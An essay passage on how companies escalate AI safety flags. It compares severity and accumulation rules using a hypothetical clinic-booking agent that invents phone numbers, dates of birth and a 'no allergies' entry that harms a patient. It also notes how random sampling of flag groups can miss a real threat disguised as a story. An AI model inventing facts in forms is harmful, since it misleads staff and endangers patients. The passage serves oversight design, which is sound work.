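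Reviewing a random sample from each group of flags is a poor way to find a dangerous person. If one real threat is in a group of 400 that the software has labelled "violent fiction", a random five has about a 1% chance of including it. Reviewers would almost certainly miss someone who described a real plan as a story. Grouping by behaviour can also scatter one user's flags across several groups, so that nobody sees that the user who asked about weapons on Monday asked about a school's opening hours on Thursday. Grouping by user as well would show this, but keeping such records reduces users' privacy.

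A label can also become outdated. Reviewers who found a group harmless in March may still be clearing it in June, when it has doubled in size and half of it is something new. Sidhu and colleagues accept that companies need to merge and prioritise alerts, but they would forbid any rule that hides alerts in high-severity categories or new types of anomaly. They also want the rules to be transparent and auditable. For the violent fiction group, that might mean a person reads every flag that names a real place or a date, however many stories surround it.

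### One incident under two rules

Suppose a company's agent books appointments for clinics and sometimes makes up an answer when it doesn't have one for a required field. Under a severity rule, staff escalate an event only once it has caused serious harm, which is roughly how the laws work. Under an accumulation rule, three separate observations of the same behaviour within 90 days lead to a review, even if they come from different teams or model versions.

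| Date | What happens | Separate observations | Severity rule | Accumulation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A monitor flags an invented phone number, and a reviewer confirms it | 1 | Closed as minor | Counted |
| 11 March | A clinic complains about an invented insurance number | 2 | Closed as minor | Counted |
| 12 March | A support worker forwards the complaint to the engineers | 2 | Closed as minor | Same event, so not counted |
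| 20 March | A tester sees the next version invent a date of birth | 3 | Closed as minor | Review begins |
| 4 April | The agent enters "no allergies" for a patient it never asked, and a nurse notices | 4 | Closed, as nobody was hurt | Probably prevented |
| 19 April | It does the same again, and the patient has a severe reaction to a drug | 5 | Escalated | Probably prevented |

Under the accumulation rule, the head of agent safety accepts the case on 21 March. She writes that the agent may invent medical facts, although nobody has yet seen it do so. A search of the logs finds 60 invented answers in 300,000 forms, four of them in medical fields. The product manager wants to wait for the new version in May. The head of agent safety appeals, and a director decides in her favour on 24 March. The company stops the agent from filling in medical fields, leaves the rest of the service running, and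 tells the clinic, the support worker and the tester.

She keeps the case open until the engineers have retrained the new version and run it on 20,000 test forms. At the old rate of one invention in 5,000 forms, they would expect four. They find none, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed. She records this result in her closing note and adds that one confirmed invention in a medical field will reopen the case.

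Under the severity rule, the same search would have started on or after 19 April, with a patient already in hospital. A better severity rule would rate what could have happened, and would have escalated the nurse's discovery on 4 April. The accumulation rule was even faster because it didn't require anyone who saw a wrong phone number to think of the allergy field too.

It also produces reviews that find no problem. If the company tracks 500 behaviours and each receives an average of half a harmless report in 90 days, about seven will reach three reports by chance, which is manageable. If use of the product doubles, the average rises to one and about 40 will reach three, so the number of reports needed to trigger a review has to rise with use. The count also has to exclude flags that nobody has checked, because with 1,000 false flags a day, a common behaviour could reach three within a morning.

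Anyone can invent a case that favours one rule. If the allergy error had come first, the accumulation rule would not have helped that patient. A company needs both rules, because a single grave event should be escalated without waiting for two more.

### Which of these rules anyone has tested

| Rule | Nearest evidence | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Inquiries describe what happened without one | Proposal |
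| Handover on acceptance | A reviewer suggested confirmation of receipt after one English case | Proposal |
| Feedback | Professionals said discouraging responses had put them off sharing | Law in California, and soon in Illinois, for a few employees; effect unknown |
| A route for disagreement | Some English staff felt more able to "share a professional difference" | Proposal |
| A trigger for accumulated concerns | Statisticians tested sequential methods on past hospital records | Proposal |
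| A written reason for closing | In psychology experiments, arguing against one's own view reduced overconfidence | Proposal |
| Grouping of flags | Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts | Proposal |

The accumulation trigger has the best support, because one such test closely matched the official findings on heart surgery in Massachusetts. But deaths are easier to count than invented answers, which a company would first have to define. The American trial of risk scores also suggests that people decide better when they can see the history, though it did not test a rule about when to look at it. The evidence for written reasons is less direct. It concerns arguing against one's own view, so a note that closes a concern should probably include the best case for keeping it open.

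The new laws will produce some figures through annual summaries of critical safety incidents, which California must publish from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The summaries will cover only critical incidents, so the phone number, the insurance number and the date of birth would not appear in any of them.
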